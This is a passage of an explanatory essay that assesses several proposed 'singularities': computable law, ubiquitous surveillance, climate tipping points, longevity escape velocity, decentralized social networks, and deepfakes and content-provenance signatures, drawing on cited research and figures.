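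Markou starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as autopoietic, or self-producing. A judgment counts as law because it builds on earlier judgments, statutes and contracts, and later ones will build on it. Lawyers and judges also revise the doctrines as they apply them. Luhmann contrasted legal rules with forecasts. When a weather forecast fails, people correct the forecast, but when somebody steals, they keep the rule against theft and punish the thief. A legal system needs time for hearings, reasons and appeals so that it can uphold a rule that people break while still listening to arguments that the rule is wrong. Markou calls these delays "structured friction". He considers them part of what law is and thinks it is a mistake to treat them as an inefficiency.

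He identifies four ways in which automated systems remove the friction. The driver's case can illustrate each of them:

- Selection moves upstream. If the designers of the form include no question about who sets her routes, that fact never counts.
- Anticipation replaces judgment. She and the company act on the predicted result, and no dispute ever reaches a court.
- Technical interfaces determine what people can dispute. She can correct an entry on the form but can't challenge the choice of questions or the score that separates employees from contractors.
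- Time shrinks. If the system detects a misclassified worker and fines the company immediately, nobody argues about it before the penalty.

Human discretion remains, but it shifts to the people who choose the questions, the training cases, the thresholds and the exceptions. They now make the most important decisions, often under procurement contracts that courts and voters can't easily reach. People still use the words "rule", "fact" and "reason", but the system works more like a thermostat. Markou calls this "engineered autopoiesis". He sees parts of it already in the risk scores that some American judges consult at sentencing, in automated welfare decisions, and above all in the moderation of online platforms, where few public duties slow it down.

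Markou would allow computers in the law, but he wants people to be able to challenge a system's categories as well as its results, officials to give reasons beyond a score, and procedures to leave time for objections. He would keep detection, decision and enforcement separate and send appeals to a different system, since rerunning the same model is "a loop". He also wants public bodies to govern the choice of what to measure, and courts to keep hearing evidence that fits no standard form.

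Aidid and Alarie wrote three years before this, so their published replies address earlier critics. They say that computational law, like ordinary law, is built from established rules and facts. They regard the defence of complexity as elitist, because it keeps lawyers indispensable and treats other people's liberty and property as material for experiments. They answer Weber that most people have never been able to predict the law, and that the law already treats individuals differently, for example through standards of care. Markou responds that a different process can use the same rules and facts. He grants that today's technical limits are probably temporary and that it is worth trying to govern the systems better.

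His argument is strongest against automatic enforcement and much weaker against advice. A driver who looks up her chances and then sues still faces all the friction of going to court, and Davidov's scheme also keeps the courts open. That friction costs money, and a delivery company can usually afford more of it than a driver can. Markou admits that courts are slow, costly and unequal, but claims that access to the design of legal software is even more unequal. That is plausible, though he supports it with examples rather than measurements. The driver probably cares less about whether the new system deserves the name "law" than about whether she can get a wrong decision reversed.

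Alarie has moved further from this position. In their July 2026 book *Superjustice*, he and Samuel Becher argue that if law becomes computable, institutions built around "scarcity, delay, and inconsistency" lose their reason to exist. Markou would agree about scarcity and inconsistency, but he wants to keep some of the delay.

### Eliot's twelve parameters

Some of these writers disagree because they picture different events. Lance Eliot, an AI researcher and fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, tried to make such assumptions explicit by listing twelve parameters, each with a range, and asking anyone who discusses the legal singularity to mark a position on all of them. Alarie's version, in its 2016 and 2023 forms, fits these parameters roughly as follows.

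| Parameter | Range | Alarie's version |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Before or after the technological singularity | Does not depend on it |
| Pace | Gradual to instantaneous | Gradual |
| Capability of the AI | About human level to superhuman | No superintelligence needed |
| Legal certainty | Some doubt left to absolute | Near-absolute in 2016, "practical" by 2023 |
| Scope | Some fields of law to all of it | Tax first, then everything |
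| Legal profession | Assisted to replaced | Assisted at first, later unclear |
| Social outcome | Dystopian to utopian | Much better than today |
| Justice | Less to more | More |
| Paradoxes | Whether a system clever enough to end uncertainty could still have obvious flaws | Not addressed |
| Defeaters | Obstacles from inside or outside the legal profession | People may slow it down |
| Explainability | Inscrutable to clear | Inscrutable in 2016, knowable by 2023 |
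| Control | Human to automated | Mixed |

Eliot also set out seven levels of automation. Level 0 is paper, level 1 covers word processors and online documents, and level 2 includes machine learning that predicts cases. Level 3 is semi-autonomous legal reasoning, which in 2020 existed mostly as prototypes. A legal singularity could start at level 4, when AI reasons autonomously within one field, such as family law. The AI's reasoning would cover all law at level 5 and become superhuman at level 6, if level 6 is possible. On this view, different fields could reach the singularity at different times, with tax law perhaps decades ahead of criminal law.

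The parameters are useful for comparing authors, and they show how far Alarie's position on certainty moved. Eliot had objected that absolute certainty is an impossible standard, because the slightest doubt would mean that the singularity had not arrived. But Eliot's list mixes features of the event itself, such as its scope and certainty, with its possible causes and consequences. Two people who agree completely about the event could still choose opposite ends of the scale for justice.

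A bigger problem is that the levels measure how independently a machine works, while the legal singularity is about how certain the law is. An autonomous AI judge could be as unpredictable as a human one, and a table of fixed penalties for parking offences gives almost complete certainty at level 0. None of the twelve parameters measures how much of people's behaviour anyone can observe, so the scheme hardly captures Hulme's version.

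### Hulme's surveillance and its missing threshold

Hulme explained his version on the *Super Data Science Podcast* by referring to the film *Minority Report*, in which psychics foresee crimes and the police act on their visions. He added that his employer, WPP, works to understand and influence what people perceive so that they buy things, which he called an "incredibly powerful position".

He sets no threshold for "ubiquitous", so it could mean a camera in every street, a continuous record of every person, or one system that combines all the records, which are very different amounts of surveillance. His later wording adds easy prediction and manipulation, but the threshold is still unclear because some behaviour is very easy to predict. For example, a program can usually predict correctly that an office worker will commute on Monday, but that prediction gives nobody much power.

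Hulme's comparison with the film becomes difficult with rare acts. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million will commit a serious violent crime next month, and a system flags 99 of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 10,098 people, of whom 9,999 are innocent. The police could watch all of them but could not justly arrest them, and if they prevented a crime, they could seldom prove that it would have happened.

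The best-known tests of predictions about individuals are discouraging. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, a risk score that Markou discusses and that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use in sentencing. They found that it correctly predicted whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend within two years about 65 per cent of the time, and that untrained people recruited online did about as well. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported that 160 teams had used years of survey data on more than 4,000 families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades and whether the family would face eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. These tests show that large amounts of data about people had not made their lives easy to predict, but they don't rule out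 Hulme's singularity, because both are older than today's AI and neither used anything like continuous surveillance.

Influencing a group of people is easier than predicting what each of them will do. If an advertisement raises the share of viewers who buy a product from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, sales go up by a fifth, although the advertiser still can't tell which viewers will buy. A government could discourage protest by making everyone slightly more afraid, without knowing who would have protested. Hulme's later definition requires both prediction and manipulation, but manipulation could become dangerous long before anyone could predict individuals well.

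### What each version needs

Neither version requires superintelligence. Alarie distinguished his idea from Kurzweil's at the outset, and Eliot concluded that it seems to need neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. Alarie's version needs good predictions and legislatures willing to act on them. Hulme's needs sensors, records, models that find patterns in the data, and an organization with the power to use the results. Greater intelligence would help both versions, but it would not stop people from disagreeing about what gig workers deserve, and it could not predict an assault that depends on a chance meeting outside a bar.

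The two ideas are separate in principle, but Alarie's could bring Hulme's about. A speed limit set for one driver works only if the system has data on the driver's identity and experience and the car's current location. More generally, Markou writes that real-time law presupposes "comprehensive observability of social activity". Satalia, Hulme's company, combines the two ideas in its scenario for 2045, in which AI drafts the rules while automated systems monitor workplaces and trigger sanctions without human involvement. Much of tax law could probably become complete without such monitoring, because taxpayers already report most of the relevant facts. Microdirectives for driving, working or drinking would require it, and enforcers would have to know more about each person as the rules became more closely fitted to individuals.

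## The environmental singularity

Hulme's environmental singularity is the point where humanity either loses or gains control of the planet's ecosystems. It does not require anything to grow towards infinity. AI Magazine calls it a tipping point, which is a more exact idea than a singularity. Scientists have spent decades looking for tipping points in ice sheets, forests and ocean currents, so there is plenty of evidence on the possible loss of control.

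### How a small push tips a system

The simplest model of a tipping point is a single equation:

x′ = a + x − x³

Suppose x describes the vegetation of a region, with negative values for forest and positive ones for savanna, and a is the pressure that heat and drought put on the forest. When a is 0, the vegetation stops changing (x′ = 0) at x = −1, 0 and 1. Forest at −1 and savanna at 1 are stable, because the vegetation returns to them after a small shock. The point at 0 is unstable, so a region just below it drifts back to forest and a region just above it turns into savanna.

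As a rises, the forest state and the watershed move towards each other. At any resting point, a = x³ − x. For negative x, x³ − x peaks at 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, where 3x² = 1 and x ≈ −0.577. If a goes any higher, the forest state no longer exists and only savanna is left.

| Pressure a | Resting state while a rises | Resting state while a falls again |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
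| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Raising a from 0.38 to 0.40 destroys the forest, but lowering it to 0.38 does not bring the forest back. The savanna state disappears only when a falls below −0.385, so restoring the forest takes a change about forty times as large as the one that destroyed it.

Unlike in a finite-time singularity, x stays finite, but the forest's sensitivity grows without limit as a approaches 0.385. At a = 0.38, a small increase in a shifts the resting state about ten times as far as it does at a = 0, and the forest takes about ten times as long to recover from a small shock. Researchers look for this kind of slow recovery as an early warning.

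A system can recover from crossing the threshold briefly. If a jumps from 0.30 to 0.40, x takes about 15 units of time to climb from −0.79 to −0.34, which is the watershed when a is 0.30. The forest recovers only if a returns to 0.30 before then. A unit of time might be a few years for a coral reef and centuries for an ice sheet. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of a 2025 assessment, likewise distinguishes fast systems, which limit how hot the planet can safely become even briefly, from slow ones, which limit how long it can stay hot.

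### Boundaries crossed and systems near tipping

Researchers have set nine planetary boundaries, or limits on processes such as climate change, freshwater use and species loss. Potsdam-Institut für Klimafolgenforschung's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) found that people had crossed seven of them, each by more than ever before. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that climate change, the loss of living nature, nutrient pollution and synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are at increasing risk. The ozone layer and airborne particles are still within their global limits, and both have improved over the past decade, although the ozone layer's recovery has slowed.

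The climate rating depends on the measurement. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion to the report, puts carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million. That is well above the boundary of 350 but below 450, where the high-risk zone begins according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. The extra heat that human activity traps is much further over its boundary, at 3.1 watts per square metre compared with 1.

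A planetary boundary is a cautious limit, not a tipping point. People add about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen to the land each year, well over the boundary of 62 million. Excess nitrogen can tip individual lakes into a state without oxygen, but nobody has found a threshold at which it would tip the whole planet. Globaia writes that none of the breaches is permanent yet. That is too hopeful about species, which are dying out at roughly ten times the rate the boundary allows.

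Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) cover tipping itself better in *Status of Earth system tipping points*. They looked for feedbacks that would keep a change going without further pressure. Their confidence ratings concern whether a system can tip under plausible conditions, not whether it will. The table combines these ratings with temperature estimates from the same assessment.

| System | Confidence that it can tip | Global warming at which it may tip |
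|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | High | 1.2°C (range 1–1.5°C) |
| Greenland ice sheet | High | About 1.5°C (range 0.8–3.4°C) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | High | About 1.5°C |
| Permafrost on land | Medium, region by region | About 1.5°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north | Medium | About 2°C |
| Amazon rainforest | High locally, low for the whole forest | Below 2°C, combined with deforestation |
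| Indian summer monsoon | Uncertain | No estimate |

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) reports that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. At that rate, warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030 and 2°C in the late 2040s, though the range puts 2°C anywhere from 2041 to 2057. The thresholds are more uncertain than the warming. The planet could already have passed Greenland's threshold, or, at the current rate, it could take until about 2100 to reach it.

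Coral reefs are the best candidate for a system that is already tipping. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) reports that between 2023 and 2025 more than 80 per cent of reefs experienced heat severe enough to cause bleaching, in which corals expel the algae that feed them. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) adds that small refuges may survive. Warming had passed the central estimate for the tipping point, 1.2°C, by 2023, but the researchers announced the crossing only two years later, after a year above 1.5°C and once they were surer that such heat would soon be normal, so even in the clearest case the timing depended on expert judgement.

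Greenland's ice sheet would take far longer to collapse completely, between 1,000 and 10,000 years, and would raise the sea by about seven metres. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite a model in which the southern part of the sheet melts and can fully regrow only if greenhouse gases fall below pre-industrial levels, and even then over tens of thousands of years. The ice sheet could pass the point of no return in the 2030s without anyone noticing anything unusual that year.

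### Do the thresholds add up to one event?

Most of these thresholds are local or regional. Glaciers and permafrost, for example, can tip region by region, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues think neither has a single global tipping point. A single global event would happen only if the collapse of one system caused others to collapse.

A chain reaction needs strong links between systems that are already close to their thresholds. A second copy of the equation can illustrate this by representing a second system, on which the pressure rises by 0.1 for every unit that x rises in the first. When the first system tips, its x rises by about 1.73, which adds 0.17 to the pressure on the second. That is enough to tip the second system if the pressure on it was already 0.25, but not if it was 0.15.

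Most of the 20 links that Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed make tipping more likely, though a few may make it less likely. The Atlantic circulation is involved in 45 per cent of the links. Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* describes a chain in which melting ice weakens the Atlantic circulation, which then dries out the Amazon. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues think a collapse of the circulation might help to stabilize the southern Amazon. Both could be right about different parts of the forest, but forecasting a cascade would require knowing which effect is larger.

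*The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (Ripple et al., 2026) describes the nearest thing to a single event, a "hothouse" path. Eos reports that the paper identifies 16 systems that could tip, ten of which would speed up warming. If temperatures stayed too far above 1.5°C for too long, these feedbacks could commit the planet to a much hotter future even if people later cut their emissions sharply. That would be a loss of control, but nobody knows where the threshold lies, and different parts of the change would take anywhere from decades to millennia. The evidence so far fits a series of overlapping losses better than one singularity.

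### Chomaz's collapse of scales

Jean-Marc Chomaz, a researcher at the French organization CNRS, describes a single singularity (Chomaz 2025). He sees the climate crisis as a passage out of a well-ordered world in which processes had separate scales of time and space, with smaller scales nested inside larger ones. In the singularity these scales converge, so people can no longer separate the instant from the century, the local from the planetary or the individual from the collective. The world beyond the singularity is discontinuous and unpredictable. He hopes that fictions created through research in art and science will help people choose a path through it.

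This is a good description of the choices people face, since a few decades of emissions can determine sea levels for thousands of years. It is less accurate about the physics, because the timescales have not merged into one. Reefs still respond within years and ice sheets over millennia, so an ice sheet can survive a temporary overshoot that would kill a reef.

Chomaz and Hulme both describe a singularity beyond which the world is unpredictable, but Hulme thinks people might gain control there. *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point* gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that societies have lost their understanding of environmental systems in trying to control parts of them. Computers have since cut the time needed to process information almost to zero, while people take up to fifteen years to adjust to technological changes that now come every five or six years. Faster machines could therefore give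 people more control over each part of the environment while reducing their understanding of the whole.

### Could AI halve the energy people use?

Hulme argues for the hopeful outcome by claiming that AI in supply chains could "easily halve" the energy needed to run the planet. Industry and freight together use about half of the world's energy. If "supply chains" means everything involved in making and moving goods, those activities would have to use almost no energy to produce the saving on their own. The saving is impossible if the term covers only freight and warehouses, which use little more than a tenth of the world's energy.

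Hulme's claim is about ten times as large as an estimate from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. The agency calculated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, but warned that nothing yet ensured such use. Its figure measures emissions rather than energy, and AI has improved a great deal since.

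Critics often object that AI itself uses too much electricity. The same agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. That could strain local grids. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the 2030 figure would still be less than 1 per cent of total energy use. Spending on data centres has risen sharply since that forecast, which may prove too low. Even three times the forecast demand would cancel only a small part of a true halving, though it would matter much more if the real saving were nearer 5 per cent.

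The rebound effect is a stronger objection. When something takes less energy, it usually gets cheaper and people use more of it. If software halved the fuel needed for each delivery and customers then ordered 60 per cent more deliveries, fuel use would fall by 20 per cent instead of 50. The Great Simplification's *AI, Climate and the Environment* (2024), a set of background notes for a podcast, accuses AI's promoters of ignoring its effect across the economy. Economists disagree about how large the rebound is, and governments could limit it by taxing fuel or capping emissions.

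A real halving would slow climate change but not stop it. With today's mix of fuels, it would roughly halve the carbon dioxide that comes from energy. Oceans and land absorb about half of today's emissions, so the amount in the air would almost stop rising at first, then climb again as they absorbed less. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Krohn suggested AI might also help to make nuclear fusion work, and Hulme agreed that new energy sources could help people control their ecosystem. Plentiful clean energy would do much more for the climate than shorter delivery routes, but it would not by itself reduce fertilizer use, forest clearing or chemical pollution. Cheap power for machinery could also make it easier to clear land.

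### What control would mean

In the simple model, people can change the pressure a but not the vegetation x. As long as the forest state exists, keeping a low is enough to preserve the forest. Once the region has become savanna, people can bring the forest back if they can reduce a below −0.385, but if they can reduce it only to 0, the forest is permanently lost. In this sense, people have lost control of an ecosystem when nothing they can do would restore it.

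By this definition, control is lost at a threshold in the ecosystem, while gaining it depends on what people can and will do about the pressures on the ecosystem, so the two do not share a threshold. People could remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example, although Ripple and colleagues warn that removing enough after an overshoot may not be feasible. A better removal method could make an otherwise permanent loss reversible, but it could arrive before, after or without the loss.

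Both can happen at once. The Stockholm Resilience Centre announced that coral reefs were passing their tipping point, but also that solar and wind power had crossed "positive tipping points", beyond which their growth sustains itself. People were losing an ecosystem while gaining some control over the warming that was destroying it. The ozone layer's recovery is an example of control without a singularity. Governments banned the chemicals that were damaging the layer, and it has been healing slowly since.

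Air pollution shows how much harder it would be to control everything together. Pollution cuts have reduced the amount of airborne particles worldwide, but those particles cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* lists their weaker cooling effect among the causes of the record rate of warming. Anyone controlling the planet's ecosystems would have to manage many such trade-offs and decide whose interests came first when a change helped one region and harmed another.

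People also probably do not need this much control. The climate stayed fairly stable for about 11,700 years without anyone managing it, long enough for farming and cities to develop. A more modest goal is to reduce the pressures until natural feedbacks can keep the climate stable again, which is neither of the two outcomes Hulme describes.

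## The social, political and ethical singularities

Hulme's environmental singularity concerns the environment, but the names of his social, political and ethical singularities are less descriptive. The social singularity is the end of death from ageing, the political one depends on whether people can authenticate what is true, and the ethical one is the arrival of conscious machines that deserve moral consideration. Death rates would show whether the social singularity had arrived, and tests of how well people and software recognize fakes would help with the political one. There is no agreed way to tell whether the ethical one has arrived.

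### De Grey's methuselarity

Hulme counts the end of ageing as a social singularity because, he told AI Magazine, it would change how people educate themselves and form relationships. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that people sometimes call it the "methuselarity", and that the subject was outside his expertise. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey coined the word in 2009, after Methuselah, who lives to 969 in the Bible.

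De Grey had described the threshold five years earlier in *Escape Velocity* (2004), where he compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the jumper away from the ground. Kurzweil's "longevity escape velocity", a gain of at least a year of life expectancy per year, is the same idea.

According to American life tables quoted in *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, a man of 60 can expect to live another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. His remaining life expectancy falls by only 0.75 years over the year because he has survived twelve months in which some men of his age died. If medicine added 0.2 years to the life expectancy of 61-year-olds in that time, he would have 21.24 years left at 61. If it added 0.75, he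 would still have 21.79, so at 60 he needs slightly less than a gain of a year per year. A full year's gain would leave him with 22.04 years, more than he had at 60.

De Grey states the threshold in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If the risk at every age also fell by about 10 per cent a year, the two changes would cancel out and a person's own risk would stay level. The figures for the 60-year-old imply a risk of about 1.2 per cent a year. If that risk never rose, he could expect to live more than another 80 years. Each new life table would still show only about 22, because life tables use current death rates and leave out future improvements. If death rates fell by only 2 per cent a year, his risk would still double about every nine years, compared with every seven if they did not fall.

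De Grey thinks medicine could cross the threshold by repairing the molecular and cellular damage that builds up with age, which he divides into seven categories. A first generation of treatments that lengthened healthy life by 30 per cent would give patients about twenty more years, during which researchers could develop a second generation. He concluded that if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

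His 2009 essay (abstract reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselarity*) added that the rate of improvement needed to keep people alive would decline after the threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that damage builds up by one unit a year and a healthy body can bear at most 50 units. At 50, a person receives a treatment that repairs half of all the kinds of damage. This leaves 25 units, and the untreatable kinds add only half a unit a year, so the person reaches the limit again at 100. A second treatment that repairs half of the remaining kinds postpones the limit to age 200, and a third to 400. So researchers have 50 years to find the second treatment, 100 to find the third and 200 to find the fourth.

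The methuselarity can continue even if each improvement takes longer than the last, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. The example assumes that very old bodies do not develop new and worse kinds of damage, but nobody knows what would kill a 200-year-old.

According to Gefen, Kurzweil accepts that even a complete success would not prevent deaths from accidents, violence and infections. At a constant risk of death of one in 1,000 a year, people would live for another 1,000 years on average, but half of them would die within about 690 years.

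### Are people getting closer to escape velocity?

24 Канал reports that Kurzweil says medical research already adds about four months to people's life expectancy for each year they live, and that it will add a full year by 2029. He gave Gefen a date of 2032.

Recent measured gains are much smaller than Kurzweil's four months, or about 120 days, a year. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s, life expectancy at birth rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, it was rising by 55 days a year for men and 35 for women.

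The slowdown was uneven. In the tenth of regions where men lived longest, yearly gains in male life expectancy fell only from 90 days in the 1990s to 77 in the 2010s. In the bottom tenth, they fell from 129 to 59. Life expectancy in the leading regions had not reached a limit, at least for men, and much of the slowdown elsewhere came from deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which doctors already know a good deal about preventing.

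Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, compared life expectancy by year of birth. In the longest-lived of 23 rich countries, each cohort born between 1900 and 1938 lived about 0.46 years longer than the one before. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort for people born from 1939 to 2000, and none of these cohorts would live to 100 on average. Some of the methods had underestimated the life expectancy of earlier cohorts, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown.

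In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from children under five, and only 5 per cent from people over 60. Saving a baby adds about eighty years of life, compared with only a few for a person of 85, but rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent. The old trend was therefore a poor guide to the future, but its end is little evidence of whether anyone can repair ageing.

Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a 2024 paper by the public health researcher Jay Olshansky and his colleagues, who examined life expectancy in the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States from 1990 to 2019. Gains slowed almost everywhere. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100. Olshansky's team defined radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years in life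 expectancy per year, and called it "implausible" in this century unless somebody slows ageing itself. Even that gain is less than a third of what the methuselarity requires.

De Grey answered in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that the paper proves large gains need a breakthrough, which nobody disputes, but gives no reason to think one implausible. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, said the paper changed nothing about the bet. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* likewise calls the limit a glass floor for mortality and notes that past data cannot show whether it will break.

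They are right about the logic, but the same logic means that the data don't support de Grey. According to a calculation in Olshansky's paper, raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates. That is close to the 10 per cent cut de Grey needs every year.

Chamie (2026), in *Living Longer at Age 80*, reports that life expectancy at 80 is still increasing worldwide. But Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, found that in industrialized countries with good records, the death rates of different populations converge at age 95 to 100, the same as three decades earlier. If medicine had begun to slow ageing itself, that age would probably have started to rise.

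In 2004 de Grey also set an early test, giving a high probability that researchers with perhaps $100 million a year could, within ten years, treble the remaining lifespan of mice first treated at two-thirds of their normal age. Ten years later researchers had not produced such mice, but they had not received that much funding either. People who expect a breakthrough now put more hope in AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that significant advances in curing disease would come within 12 to 18 months, and spoke of "death becoming a choice". TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) points out that people have been promising huge breakthroughs in the next 12 to 18 months since ChatGPT appeared. Gefen notes that most work on ageing itself is still in cells, animals or preliminary human trials.

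The methuselarity would show up in death rates, though not immediately. The easing of the pandemic cut the American age-adjusted death rate by about 9 per cent in 2022, a fall that could be mistaken for escape velocity. Ten years of 10 per cent annual falls would be much stronger evidence, since they would reduce the risk of death at every age by about two-thirds. Even then, nobody could be sure the falls would continue. Olshansky told Popular Mechanics that he regards escape velocity as a kind of voodoo demography, and that confirming that a treatment adds twenty years of life requires people who have lived them.

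### Borders's networks and Praszkier's sudden peace

Other writers have used "social singularity" for more obviously social events. The American writer Max Borders, in *The Social Singularity* (2018), argued that decentralized technology would let people replace hierarchies such as governments and large companies with networks that they join by choice. He expected these networks to make people collectively intelligent enough to work and compete with AI. His main example was the blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner controls. People can use one to hold money or to make contracts that execute automatically.

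In 2016 thousands of people put money into The DAO, an early experiment in running an investment fund with code on the Ethereum blockchain instead of managers. An attacker exploited a flaw in the code to drain about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the shared record and return the money, so they relied on the kind of political decision that the code was supposed to make unnecessary. Decentralized technology doesn't always spread power either. In 2022 the analysis company Chainalysis found that in ten large organizations of this kind, fewer than 1 per cent of the holders of voting tokens had 90 per cent of the votes.

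Borders gives no threshold for his singularity. A reasonable sign of it would be that most people relied on such networks for things they now get from states and companies, such as money, insurance and dispute resolution, and could leave a network that treated them badly. This could happen without longer lives or superintelligence. Hulme's singularity could also happen without Borders's, since a dictatorship could cure ageing.

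The Polish psychologist Ryszard Praszkier applies "singularity" to significant, abrupt and unpredictable events in society, especially the turning points of peaceful movements. His five cases are the American civil rights movement, Poland's Solidarity, the Arab Spring, Ukraine's Euromaidan and the end of political violence in the Basque Country. His use of the term is closer to Maxwell's example of a rock balanced on a watershed than to Kurzweil's curve of accelerating technological progress.

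The Basque armed group ETA killed 829 people in its campaign for independence from Spain. By 2009, 64 per cent of people rejected ETA completely and only 1 per cent fully supported it, according to a survey by the University of the Basque Country. Peace groups had been demonstrating for years, and the region had grown rich through cooperatives that violence could only harm. In October 2011 ETA announced that it was giving up armed action permanently. Praszkier calls the decision sudden and unexpected, and attributes it to the accumulated pressure of civil society.

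Unlike the methuselarity, this event has an exact date. It was less of a surprise than he suggests, because ETA had declared a ceasefire the year before, and international mediators had publicly asked it to end its armed campaign three days before it did so.

Praszkier thinks four features make such a turning point more likely: a big positive idea, networks of trust, a shared culture, and leadership spread among many people. He found them in five movements that he had chosen because they succeeded. He also discusses one failure, Occupy, which he thinks lacked a positive idea and the right kind of leadership, but testing his claim properly would require counting the movements that had all four features and still achieved nothing. His social singularities are also frequent and often local, so he no longer uses the word to mean a single break in human history.

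### How well people and software spot fakes

Hulme's political singularity depends on whether people can tell real images, audio and video from those that AI has made or altered. People using only their eyes and ears mostly cannot. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Alexander Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent, with a margin of error that included the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People did slightly better with audio and video than with still images, and training and other aids raised the average to about 65 per cent.

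Thomas Roca and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft got a similar result in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, which reports an online quiz where some 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images and were right 62 per cent of the time. Both studies used generators older than those of late 2026, and people would probably do worse now. But test subjects see a clip without its context, whereas a person who gets a strange video call from the boss can hang up and ring back.

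Deepfake-detection software does better in the laboratory than in use. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated online during 2024 and ran leading free detectors on them. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier test collections. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, so a new generator can make it out of date.

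### What a signature can prove

Another approach is to prove that genuine recordings are genuine. The main technical standard, C2PA, which companies often market as "Content Credentials", works as follows:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the file. Changing even one pixel would give a different hash.
2. It adds a record of where the file came from, such as the device, the time and whether AI was involved.
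3. It signs the hash and the record with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that says whose key it is.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If either does not match, somebody has altered the file or the record.
5. An editing program that follows the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the viewer can see the file's history.

The mathematics is reliable, but other parts of the system can fail. The simplest attack is to delete the record, which a screenshot does automatically. A missing record proves nothing, because most genuine recordings have never had one. Platforms may also ignore a record that is present. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users in any way that the video was not real.

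Signers can also make mistakes. In 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function to get it to sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

These failures show that Hulme's phrase "authenticate what is true" combines two tasks, authenticating a recording and checking whether the claims made in it or about it are true. A signature can show that a file came from a particular camera and has not been changed since, but not that the politician in the video is telling the truth or that a riot in a genuine clip happened in the city the caption names. People could still live in what Hulme calls a post-truth world even if every recording had a perfect signature.

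### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns took up synthetic media quickly for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab (November 2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, reported that the total was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, which makes the increase sound more dramatic than it is. About 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

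Much of the AI-made material in political ads was harmless. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) describes uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose its use.

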